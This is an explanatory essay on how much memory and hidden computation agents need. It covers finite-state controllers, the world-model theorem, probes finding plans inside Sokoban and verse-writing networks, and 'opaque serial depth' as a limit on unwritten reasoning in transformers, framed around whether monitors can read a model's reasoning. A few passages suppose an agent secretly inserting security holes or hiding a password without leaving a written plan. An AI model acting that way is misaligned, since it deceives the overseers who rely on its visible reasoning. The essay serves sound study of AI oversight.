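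This is the counting argument from the dispatcher's office, stated in bits. The m bits must include everything that carries information forward. If the T-maze corridor were wide enough, an agent could walk along the left wall to mean "up" and the right wall to mean "down". It could then read the answer from its own position and would need no internal memory. Requiring the later observations to be the same after both pasts rules this out.

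The bound also applies to agents that sometimes fail. Suppose an agent sees a random code of 20 binary digits and later has to repeat all of it. Each memory setting can produce the right answer for only one code, so an agent with m bits of memory can be right for at most 2^m of the 2^20 codes. With 16 bits, its success rate is at most 1 in 16, or about 6%. Making random choices can't raise this limit.

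If a tester instead asks for one digit, picked at random, an agent with 16 bits can store the first 16 digits and guess the other four. It answers correctly 90% of the time (16/20 + 1/2 × 4/20). An agent still needs 20 bits to answer correctly every time, because any two codes differ in some digit that the tester might ask for. So a high score on questions about single facts is weak evidence that an agent has retained the whole record.

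Similar reasoning gives limits for particular kinds of neural network. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies state-space models, an alternative to transformers in which each layer updates a fixed-size list of numbers, its state, as it reads. In the paper's argument, several imaginary people each hold one part of the input and can send messages only to those holding later parts. If the network could do a task with a small state, these people could do it with short messages, so proving that the messages must be long also proves that the state must be large.

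One task is to start with a number, look it up in a table, look up the result in the next table, and so on. The tables arrive in order. A simple program only has to store the current number and whether it has already used the current table, which takes 21 bits for tables with a million entries. But a network with L layers needs much more memory to work through L + 3 tables. If each layer's state holds d numbers of p bits each, and each table has N entries, d²p must grow at least in proportion to N/L³. If the network has one more layer than there are tables, a single number of about log2 N bits per layer is enough.

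The task therefore requires very little memory, but a network with too few layers needs a large state to do it. Zubić and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case result for one family of tasks, and that their small networks are theoretical constructions that training might not find. They also show that one layer is enough if the network can write a token of reasoning after each piece of input. Writing the reasoning only after reading all the input doesn't remove the lower bound on state size.

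### When exact tracking needs unlimited memory

An agent may need unlimited memory to track its belief exactly, even with only two hidden states. Suppose a machine is either faulty or sound and never changes. At each step, the agent runs a test that is right 80% of the time, then guesses which it is. If both are equally likely at first, each "faulty" result multiplies the odds of a fault by four, and each "sound" result divides them by four. The belief therefore depends only on the difference between the numbers of "faulty" and "sound" results, but this difference can grow without limit.

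The best guess is whichever answer more results support, and no fixed amount of memory is enough to make that guess every time. With a fixed number of memory states, the agent must eventually treat two quite different leads as the same. Suppose it can't distinguish a lead of three for "faulty" from a lead of nine. If the next six results are all "sound", it should say "sound" in the first case and "faulty" in the second, but it can't tell which case it is in.

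A little memory works nearly as well, though. Suppose the agent keeps a counter with eight positions, which takes three bits. The counter goes up one for each "faulty" result and down one for each "sound" result, and stays put if a result would move it past either end. The agent says "faulty" when the counter is in the top half. In the long run, this is right 256 times out of 257 (99.6%). Four positions give 94%, and 16 positions give more than 99.99%. Three bits are therefore enough for almost any practical purpose, but an evaluator who asked only about the best strategy would conclude that the task needs unlimited memory.

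When future rewards are discounted, an agent with finite memory can perform almost optimally. If each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the previous one's, all rewards after step 100 together make up less than 0.003% of the most the agent could collect. An agent that acts optimally for 100 steps and arbitrarily afterwards therefore loses almost nothing, and it only has to distinguish the finitely many histories possible in those 100 steps.

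### Finite-state controllers

The counter is a finite-state controller. It does no calculations with probabilities and runs without a model of how the machine or the test works. *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hansen, 1997) gives a method for automatically finding good controllers that have one fixed action per memory state.

The program starts with any controller and calculates how much reward it would earn from each combination of memory state and world state. It then looks for a new memory state that would do better for at least some beliefs. If the new memory state does at least as well as an old one in every world state, the program replaces the old one with it. Otherwise, the program adds the new one to the controller. The program also deletes memory states that are no longer useful. Hansen proves that after finitely many rounds, the controller's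 reward is as close to the best possible as the user wants, even if no finite controller can reach the best exactly.

One of his examples is a company that can see whether customers buy its product but not whether they prefer its brand. The company must choose between marketing a luxury version, which costs more but builds preference for the brand, and a standard version, which more people buy. The program added one memory state in the first round, changed three in the second, and confirmed in the third that no better strategy exists.

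Hansen's follow-up, *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* (1998), reports results for nine test problems averaging about nine world states each. Five had small controllers that were exactly optimal. For the others, the program built controllers with up to several hundred memory states without reaching the optimum. Hansen concludes that a problem's difficulty depends mainly on how large a controller must be to do well, rather than on the number of states, actions and observations. Even these larger controllers need no more than about ten bits to record their current memory state.

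Improving a controller can make it grow very quickly. One round of improvement can add up to A × N^Z memory states, where A is the number of actions, N the current number of memory states and Z the number of observations. With four actions, ten memory states and five observations, that is 400,000. *Bounded Finite State Controllers* (Poupart and Boutilier, 2003) therefore fixes the number of memory states in advance and improves them one at a time. It also lets the controller choose its action and next memory state at random. This can make the controller smaller, because a random mixture of several memory states can sometimes replace a state that none of them could replace alone.

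However, the search can get stuck. Poupart and Boutilier describe a program that asks a user questions to find out what she wants. Each question carries a penalty, and the answers are of little use until the program has a series of them. A search that makes one small change at a time may therefore stop at a strategy of asking nothing. When no small change helps, their method adds one or two memory states to escape. On a problem of this kind, it consistently found the best strategy, while a standard method that only made small improvements did not.

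If a search with ten memory states fails to find a successful strategy, ten may still be enough, because the search may have got stuck. Finding a successful controller establishes an upper bound on the memory required, but establishing a lower bound takes an exhaustive search or an argument like the one about compression.

Controllers are still used. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* explains that a plan with a separate branch for every observation needs infinitely many branches if the task never ends, while a controller can return to an earlier memory state.

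### What the hardness results mean

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that finding the best strategy is PSPACE-complete when part of the world is hidden, which makes it as hard as winning with several targets against an opponent. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000) shows that looking only for strategies with a short description puts the problem in a lower class, NP^PP, but still no known fast method solves it. So no known planner can quickly find the best strategy for every task with hidden information.

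These results are much less useful for predicting how well an agent will do at a particular task, because they concern the worst case, and many POMDPs, including the T-maze, are easy. They are also about finding a strategy, which can be much harder than following one. A controller that took days to compute can run on a very simple device, and an agent may get a good strategy from training or from a person.

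The main difficulty is also time rather than memory. An agent on a run of limited length can always store everything it has observed. With eight possible observations per step, storing 100 steps of observations takes 300 bits. If the agent follows a fixed rule, it can work out its past actions from those observations.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that when the agent can see everything, a computer can find the best strategy in a reasonable time. Doing many steps of the calculation at once speeds it up much more when no chance is involved, and probably doesn't help much when chance is involved. A limit on steps that must be done one after another therefore matters for planning under chance, even if memory is plentiful.

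### Remembering and assigning credit

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a strategy from the rewards it gets. It has to remember useful observations and work out which of its earlier actions led to a reward, a task called credit assignment. An agent can fail a memory test because it never learned that an early action mattered. Ni and colleagues define one length for memory and another for credit assignment so that testers can vary them separately.

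The memory length of a strategy is the smallest number n such that its actions depend only on the last n observations and the actions between them. A strategy that uses only the current observation has a memory length of 1. An environment has two memory lengths, which measure how far back one must look to predict the next reward and the next observation. Ni and colleagues prove that some best strategy has a memory length no greater than the larger of these two. A tester can therefore get an upper bound on the memory length needed from the environment's rules, without finding a best strategy.

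The credit assignment length is the number of steps before the best action's total reward exceeds that of any worse action. If the only reward comes at the end of a run, this length can be as long as the whole run.

| Task | Steps in the longest version | Memory length of the best strategy | Upper bound from the environment | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1 |
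| Active T-Maze | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Repeat First | 831 | 2 | 831 | 1 |
| Umbrella Length | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The upper bound can be far too high. In the Repeat First task, the agent has to keep repeating the first thing it saw. The rewards depend on an observation from up to 831 steps earlier, but the agent can succeed by copying its last action, which serves as its memory.

In the Passive T-Maze, the agent sees the cue where it starts and gets a small penalty whenever it falls behind on its way to the junction, so it finds out about each mistake immediately. In the Active T-Maze, the cue is one step to the left of the start. The agent has to step away from the junction to see it, and is rewarded for that step only at the end.

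Ni and colleagues trained two kinds of small network on these mazes, each with ten random starts. One was a transformer that could read the whole run so far. The other was an LSTM, an older design that reads one step at a time and carries forward a fixed-size internal state. In the Passive T-Maze, the transformer succeeded at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTM began to fail at 250 steps, where it did worse than an agent with no memory. In the Active T-Maze, both failed at 250 steps.

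The transformer had kept the same bit for 1,500 steps in the other maze, so its failure can't be due to a lack of memory. Ni and colleagues also rule out a failure to explore, since the agents did reach the junction. Extra layers helped with credit assignment over about 100 steps, but not over longer runs. The LSTM probably failed in the Passive T-Maze because training hadn't taught it to keep the right bit. It had enough room, since its internal state had 128 numbers per layer, far more than it takes to store one bit.

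The transformer's memory advantage was much smaller in a task with images. The agent saw a colour, collected apples for a while and then had to pick the door of that colour. When it had to remember the colour for a long time, both networks chose the right door only about a third of the time, close to the rate for an agent without memory. The transformer collected many more apples, so its total reward was much higher, and a tester who looked only at that total could mistake it for better long-term memory.

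Ni and colleagues acknowledge that memory length doesn't measure how many bits an agent has to remember. The Passive T-Maze has a memory length of 1,500 but requires only one bit, while repeating a 20-digit binary code right after seeing it has a memory length of about 20 and requires 20 bits. A test that only lengthens the maze's corridor therefore measures how long an agent can keep information, and the tester has to add exits to measure how much it can keep.

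## Must an agent hold a model of the world or a plan inside?

An agent can save memory by working out its plan again as it goes instead of storing it. The extra computation this takes depends on how often it replans.

Suppose a delivery robot has a parcel for each of ten addresses and finds the shortest route by comparing all 10! (3,628,800) possible orders. It passes 20 street corners on the way to each address and has to choose a direction at each corner. The parcels still in its van show where it has yet to go, so it doesn't need to remember where it has been.

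| What the robot carries from corner to corner | Memory | Orders it compares in a day |
|---|---|---|
| The whole route | 22 bits | 3.6 million |
| The next address | 4 bits | 4.0 million |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 81 million |

Replanning at each address adds only 11% to the work, because fewer addresses remain each time. Replanning at every corner takes 20 times as much work as replanning at each address and saves four bits.

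The robot may need memory to make up for limited computation. If it can compare only 100,000 orders per turn, the first search takes 37 turns, and the robot has to store the best route so far and its place in the search between turns. A stored plan also helps if the robot estimates distances roughly instead of comparing every order. When two addresses look about equally good, small errors could make it turn back at one corner and turn round again at the next. If it stores the next address, it will keep heading there until it arrives.

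Someone could also do the search in advance and give the robot a table of 5,111 entries, with the best next address for every situation it might face at a stop. The robot would then need almost no computation, but the table would be useless the next day, when there are ten new addresses, while a street map would still work. This raises the question of whether an agent that can achieve many different goals must contain something like a map.

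### The world-model theorem

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good at enough multi-step goals must have a world model, defined as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, for every such combination. For these agents, the result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without an internal description of the world.

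The proof assumes a world with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the current state, the probabilities of moving between states never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives a goal and then chooses its actions without randomness.

A goal consists of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action there. The agent may have to achieve a sub-goal immediately, at the next step or at any later time. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in order. If a goal offers alternative sequences, its depth is the length of the longest one. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger, which gives the goal a depth of 3.

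The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to some depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that for any n above 1, the agent's choices alone are enough to calculate an estimate of each P whose error is at most

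√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.7, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. If δ is 0.9, so that the agent may do only a tenth as well as possible, the limit rises to 0.2. If the agent maintains that standard to a depth of 10,001, the limit falls to 0.02. An agent that does even a tenth as well as possible on very long tasks must therefore contain accurate information about its world.

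### Recovering the model from choices

The procedure for extracting this information resembles offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose pulling a lever rings a bell 70% of the time. A tester tells the agent to pull it ten times, and to choose at the start whether success means the bell rings at most r times or more than r times.

If r is 6, the agent should choose "more than 6", which has a 65% chance. If r is 7, it should choose "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. As the tester raises r from 0 to 10, the best possible agent switches to "at most r" when r reaches 7. From that switch, the tester can infer that the bell rings between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 1,000 pulls, the range would be about a hundredth as wide, but the goals would be much deeper.

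A less competent agent may switch in the wrong place. If δ is 0.5, it can choose any option at least half as likely to succeed as the other, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. It still can't switch at 3, because "at most 3" has only a 1% chance. The tester uses only the agent's choices, so the procedure works even if the developer keeps the network's weights secret.

Richens and colleagues also prove that no equivalent procedure exists for agents whose goals involve only the next step. To ring the bell on the next pull, an agent needs to identify the best lever, but not how often it works, so even perfect performance on such goals is not enough to work out the probabilities.

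### Knowledge in the strategy

The theorem is about knowledge built into the agent's strategy, such as knowledge stored in a neural network's weights, not memory that changes during a run. After choosing a bet, the agent only has to keep pulling the lever. It doesn't need to count the rings, so it needs almost no running memory, even though its choice reveals a probability.

The assumption that the agent can see the whole state matters because an agent that couldn't see part of the world might have to update a belief state as it went along. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what such an agent would have to learn about the hidden part to be equally flexible.

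The theorem also does not show that the agent plans. An enormous table with the right action for every goal and every history would meet its conditions, and a tester could recover the probabilities from the table in the same way. The paper acknowledges that it proves only that the strategy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model for planning.

The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 is often said to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that the controller acts deterministically, and that even a controller that does the same thing in every state would count as a model. Their own theorem avoids this problem because a tester can use the recovered probabilities to predict what the world will do.

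The proof's assumptions are easier to attack. Real agents are often good at some goals and bad at others of the same depth, which violates the competence condition. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only n particular goals, not all of them. They also tested a version of the procedure on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth, but the average error in the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This is encouraging, but a 20-state world is much simpler than an office network.

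The requirement that every state be reachable from every other is harder to defend, because agents delete files and send emails, and can't always undo these actions. The theorem also allows large relative errors about rare events, which may be the ones that matter most in safety work. If P is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can be 0.0047, so the agent could treat the event as impossible or as almost six times as likely as it is. Finally, the theorem covers only deterministic agents, and language-model agents usually choose their words partly at random.

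Brooks's view also holds in a weaker form. In the lever test, the agent must commit before it pulls, so it can't learn the probability by experimenting, but many real tasks let an agent try things first. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will have to learn partly while doing the task when nobody can learn how the world works in advance.

### Plans inside a puzzle-solving network

To find out whether a network holds a plan, researchers have to look at its activations. A common tool is the linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict some fact, such as whether the agent will later turn left. Researchers fit the weights on some runs and test the predictions on others.

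A successful probe shows that the network's activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. The probe might even be computing the answer itself from activations that only describe the scene. Researchers therefore compare it with a probe given only the raw input. They also change the activations towards those the probe associates with a different plan, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match that plan.

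*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used both methods on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid of walls and corridors. A careless push can get a box permanently stuck, so planning helps. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million moves, and its designers gave it no explicit world model or search procedure. It performs three rounds of computation per move and carries its internal state from one move to the next.

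For each square of the 8 × 8 grid, the probes predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto the square, if at all, and in which direction it would next push a box off it. They did far better than probes given only the board, even though each one used only the activations for its own square. The predictions together usually formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets, so the plans covered the rest of the puzzle, though they often contained flaws such as a missing step.

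Bush and colleagues found that these plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and that the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When they made the agent stand still for its first five moves, the plans became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation. The board didn't change during those rounds, so the network must have been building on information carried over from earlier moves.

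For the interventions, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the activations so that the probe would output "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. In the network's last layer, interventions on the agent's own path succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of the same size. Interventions on a box's path succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random changes. The box result is clearer because random changes often diverted the agent from its own path. In the first layer, the box interventions succeeded only 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random changes.

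The researchers repeated the "never" part of the change at every move, so the experiment shows that the agent acts on its plan, but not that it would keep an altered plan by itself. Testing that would require altering the plan once and seeing how long the change lasted.

Sokoban doesn't require memory, because the whole board is visible and the agent only has to reach a solved position. A player with unlimited time per move could work out the solution again each time. This network can't do that in three rounds of computation, so it benefits from keeping its unfinished plan. It uses more memory than the goal requires because its computation is limited. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet, a type of network that normally carries nothing from one move to the next and so has to form any plan from scratch on each move.

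### Plans inside a line of verse

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it sometimes chooses the rhyme before writing the second line, instead of improvising the line and looking for a rhyme at the last word. They built a substitute for parts of the model out of 30 million "features", each of which tends to become active for a recognisable idea, and traced how the features affected one another.

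In their main example, the first line ends with "grab it", and the model's second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, seven words before the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. Some of these lines made sense, but at least one, about a bot that tried to be "helpful and green", did not.

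The same kind of intervention had no effect at any other word. The model apparently stores the planned rhyme in the activations for the line break, where later forward passes can read it through the KV cache. It could have recomputed the rhyme at each word, since the first line was still in its context window, but the stored plan makes that unnecessary.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or their tools missed some of the plans. They say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples come from those successes.

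Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, criticise the study for relying on a few examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't check. They used a much simpler method on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations over 85 first lines for each rhyme and took the difference. They then added 1.5 times this difference at a single token, either the last word of a new first line or the line break after it.

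The steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. This alone doesn't prove that they plan. If steering makes the model treat "wing" as if it ended in "-ight", a model that chose a rhyme for that word only when it needed one would also produce "light".

The better evidence comes from the middle of the line. Maar and colleagues took the second lines of couplets that models had written, removed the first line and the last word, and asked the model that wrote each line to finish it. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must already have been leading up to that rhyme. The researchers found a similar effect in answers to questions, where a model has to write "an" before it can write "elephant". Planning a word or a line ahead therefore doesn't require a large model.

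### Words the model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) uses a more general method to look for plans and other unspoken thoughts. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which pattern of activations makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, on average over 1,000 texts. They could then list the words that the model's activations most favored at any point, even if the model never produced them. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

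In one of them, another couplet, the first line ended in "night" and the model was going to write "Prepared to face the coming fight". "Fight" was on the list at the start of the line. Replacing the pattern for "fight" with the one for "light" made the model write "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

Other experiments tested intermediate steps in reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model has "spider" on its list before it answers "8". When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 such questions, these swaps changed the answer to match 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The model can also represent something unrelated to what it is writing. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying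 out a sentence about a painting, it had "orange" at the top of its list partway through.

About 25 of these patterns are typically active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. This does not limit the model's total memory, since every token in the context window has its own activations, and several patterns may express one idea. When the researchers removed the ten strongest patterns at each token over a wide range of layers, the model could hardly answer two-step questions, but it judged whether a text was positive or negative about as well as before. The removal hurt its mathematics much less when it could write out its reasoning, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

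The method covers only ideas that fit into a single token, so a plan that takes a sentence to describe might show up as a few scattered words or not at all.

### Plans for days

The longest plan in any of these experiments lasted for one puzzle, and the plans in language models covered no more than a line of verse. Activations and the KV cache don't last for the several days that a longer goal can take, and software can rebuild them only while the text that produced them is still in the context window. An agent that pursues a goal for a week must therefore either store some of its plan in text or elsewhere, or work the plan out again each time.

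An agent may not need to store a plan if it can work out what to do again at each step. Suppose training has given a coding agent a tendency, held in its weights, to put security holes into the programs it writes. Each time it opens a file, it can decide what to do from the file and that tendency. Its notes would contain no plan, though it would do much the same thing every day. The workspace study included a model trained to write malicious code, and words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared on the model's internal list. Checking an agent as it acts may therefore reveal an aim that it never stores as a plan.

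This stops working when the next action depends on something the agent can no longer see or work out. If it hid a password in a randomly chosen file among 1,000 that look identical, it needs ten bits of information to go straight back to the right one. Its weights can't supply that information, because it chose the file after training. Longer goals are likely to involve more details of this kind, such as what the agent has promised to whom and which of several workable approaches it has started on.

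The studies of puzzles and verse show that networks can learn to form plans without writing them down, even when nobody designed them to. An agent may therefore have a plan that its written reasoning doesn't mention. But none of the experiments tested whether an unwritten plan would survive an interruption, a summary that replaced the original text, or an overnight break between sessions.

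## How much can a language model work out before it writes anything down?

The Sokoban network in the previous section improves its plan from one move to the next because its internal state goes back through the same layers each time. An ordinary transformer can't do that. It may hold a half-finished plan in its activations, but unless it writes something down, it has only a fixed number of layers to finish it.

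### Up and across, but not down

A language model's computation forms a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer, with the first layer at the bottom. If a model has 60 layers and has read a million tokens, the grid has 60 million cells. In each cell, a layer combines the layer below's outputs for the same token and for earlier tokens. Because each cell takes input only from the layer below, no result can build on a chain of more than 60 cells, however long the text is.

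The KV cache doesn't lift this limit. If row 40 at an early token holds an unfinished plan, later tokens can read it only from row 41 upwards, which leaves 20 layers to work on it. More text gives the model more storage and lets it do more work in parallel, but it doesn't add rows. In the first section's example of locked boxes, where each box holds the key to the next, a model that opened one box per layer could open at most 60, however large its cache was.

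Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, but a token can't carry much information. Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, in detail. Gemma picks each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so a token carries at most 18 bits. Its activations for one token at one layer are 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 1,024 times as many bits. To get a complicated intermediate result back to the first layer, the model has to write it out over many tokens.

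### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups in a row, and the task is to work out where it ends up from a list of swaps, each of two cups. A person would follow the ball one swap at a time. A machine with many processors could be quicker. It could merge swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement of the cups while merging 3 and 4, and so on down the list, then keep merging the results in pairs until one rearrangement is left. That takes six rounds for 64 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, but a model's number of layers is fixed.

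Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite several theoretical results showing that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what a shallow circuit can. Depending on the assumptions, the circuit's depth either stays constant as the input gets longer or grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Constant depth is enough to count or add up a long list if each gate can take in all the inputs at once, but most theorists believe it is not enough to follow the cups through lists of every length.

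Planning when outcomes depend on chance probably has no shortcut like merging the swaps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much such planning in a single forward pass.

A model can get past the limit by writing down intermediate results. If it writes the ball's position after every swap, each position depends only on the previous one and a single swap, so a few layers are enough for a list of any length. The same method works for any computation, because a computer program can be broken into a long series of simple logical operations, each of which uses a couple of earlier results. A model that writes one result per token can carry out the whole series with a fixed number of layers, as long as the text fits in its context window. In theory, then, a transformer that can write enough tokens can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve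 in a reasonable time.

These results describe how networks that could exist, rather than networks that training has produced, behave as inputs grow without limit. We can't tell from them whether a particular 60-layer model can follow 30 swaps without writing anything down.

### Counting the steps

To calculate a figure for a particular model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat it as a circuit of simple gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them or taking the larger, or applies a function to one number. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path. A network's depth is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and isn't vastly larger than the network. Without this size limit, every network would look shallow, because a circuit could use a huge table listing the answer to every possible input.

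The next step is to decide which points in the computation a person could read. For an ordinary language model, these are the tokens it receives and writes. *Opaque serial depth* is the greatest depth between any readable point and the readable points that feed into it.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, but the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound, and the network's own code is close to such a circuit. The algorithm works backwards from a readable output and stops at readable points. Each operation's total is its own depth plus the largest total among the operations that supply its inputs. A sum of n numbers counts as ⌈log2 n⌉ steps (the brackets mean rounding up), because a circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add those results in pairs, and so on.

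Take the paper's example of a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes 2 steps.
- Each unit in the second multiplies the four results by weights (1 step), adds them up (2 steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step), which takes 4.
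- The output multiplies four results by weights and adds them up, which takes 3.

The total is 9. If each hidden layer had 1,000 units instead of four, the total would be only 25, because the extra units work at the same time and make the sums a little deeper.

For the Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the calculation by hand, assuming the longest text each model can read.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Bound divided by layers |
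|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

The length of the text has little effect on the number of steps. In the 1B model, doubling the text adds eight steps, because only four of the 26 layers attend to all of it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that finds a bound within seconds, though its bounds for these models are 27 to 29% higher than the ones they found by hand. They tried it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a fraction of the parameters. The program gave a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth.

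Most of that gap comes from the number of layers, since the mixture-of-experts model has 28 and Gemma 3 12B has 48. At Gemma's depth per layer, 28 layers would come to about 6,600 steps. The rest comes from each layer being shallower (146 steps compared with 235), and the experts may not be the reason for that either. The mixture-of-experts model is narrower, and Gemma's layers contain extra rescaling operations that plainer designs often leave out. In the hand calculation, these operations make up 50 of the 179 steps in a typical layer of the 12B model. The text lengths also differed, at 512 tokens for the mixture-of-experts model and 128,000 for Gemma, but by the paper's formula this changes Gemma's bound by less than 2%. The result is therefore a reason to expect low depth from models with few layers, but it provides little evidence about the effect of experts.

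### A second way of counting

The permissive standard for readable text by Sheffield and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, is part of a second version of the measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published this version in 2026. It uses more powerful gates, which can each apply any function to two 32-bit values. The model's weights are also built into the gates, so one gate can often replace several. A circuit may contain up to 10^26 gates. Counted this way, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954. Of its layers, 22 contribute 73 steps each and four contribute 79 each, and choosing the token takes another 32.

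For an ordinary transformer, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log2 width⌉ + ⌈log2 length⌉ + 17)

The width is the number of activations per token at each layer, and the length is the number of tokens in the text. A model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192 (2^13) has a depth of 60 × (4 × 13 + 20 + 17) = 5,340 on a text of 2^20 tokens, or about a million. On a text of only 1,024 tokens, its depth would be 4,740. With the million-token text, doubling the width would add 240 steps, while doubling the number of layers would add 5,340.

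Gemma 3 1B now has three upper bounds on its depth: 5,728 from the program, 4,490 by hand and 1,954 with the more powerful gates. Because the bound depends on how it is calculated, two models' figures are comparable only if they were calculated in the same way. Redwood Research therefore suggests that companies that keep their designs secret report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's.

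Thresholds have the same problem. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay from September 2026, describes an earlier proposal by the researcher Fabien Roger to count a model as relying mainly on text if no unreadable path was longer than 100,000 serial operations. Roger estimated that a forward pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, takes about 400 operations, so 250 passes would fit under his threshold. For GPT-3's 96 layers, width of 12,288 and context window of 2,048 tokens, the formula above gives a depth of 8,064, so only 12 passes would fit.

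Depth has grown slowly. Redwood Research finds that, among open models, it rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If that relationship holds and developers keep increasing training at the historical rate, depth will double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Developers have made chains of reasoning longer by having models write more.

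### Designs that open another route

Other designs can do more computation on information before converting it to text. The figures in this table continue the 60-layer model example and assume 1,000 reasoning steps.

| Design | Extra route for unwritten information | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | 5,340 |
| Looped transformer, all layers run twice | Back to the first layer, once per token | 10,680 |
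| Classic recurrent network | Across to the next token without moving up a layer | Grows with every token |
| Continuous latent reasoning | Back to the first layer at every reasoning step | 5,340,000 |
| Unreadable memory | Back to the first layer in any later call | No fixed limit |

A classic recurrent network, such as the LSTM in the maze experiments, passes its state from each token to the next within the same layer. With 60 layers and a million tokens, information can take about a million steps across the grid as well as 60 steps up. State-space models such as Mamba also carry a state forward, but their updates are simple enough to merge in pairs, like the swaps of the cups, so a parallel machine could get the same result in far fewer rounds. Redwood Research counts the shallowest circuit, however the software runs, so it classes Mamba as only moderately deeper than an ordinary transformer.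 It classes Kimi-K3, a large open model with a related design, the same way, though Kimi-K3 has clearly more depth per layer than ordinary transformers.

A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before it writes each token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, describes several such models. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, so each token passes through 44 layers, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192. Looping saves parameters because the later passes reuse the same weights, but each pass takes as much computation as new layers would. A looped model can still write out a chain of thought, with more computation between tokens.

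Each pass normally keeps its own part of the KV cache. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the two passes, which halved its size but made the model worse, so they released the version with separate caches. If the second pass overwrote the first pass's entries in a shared cache, the first pass for the next token would read the second pass's results for the current one. Unwritten reasoning could then continue through two more passes at every token, so a limit of two passes per token would not limit the depth of reasoning across the whole reply.

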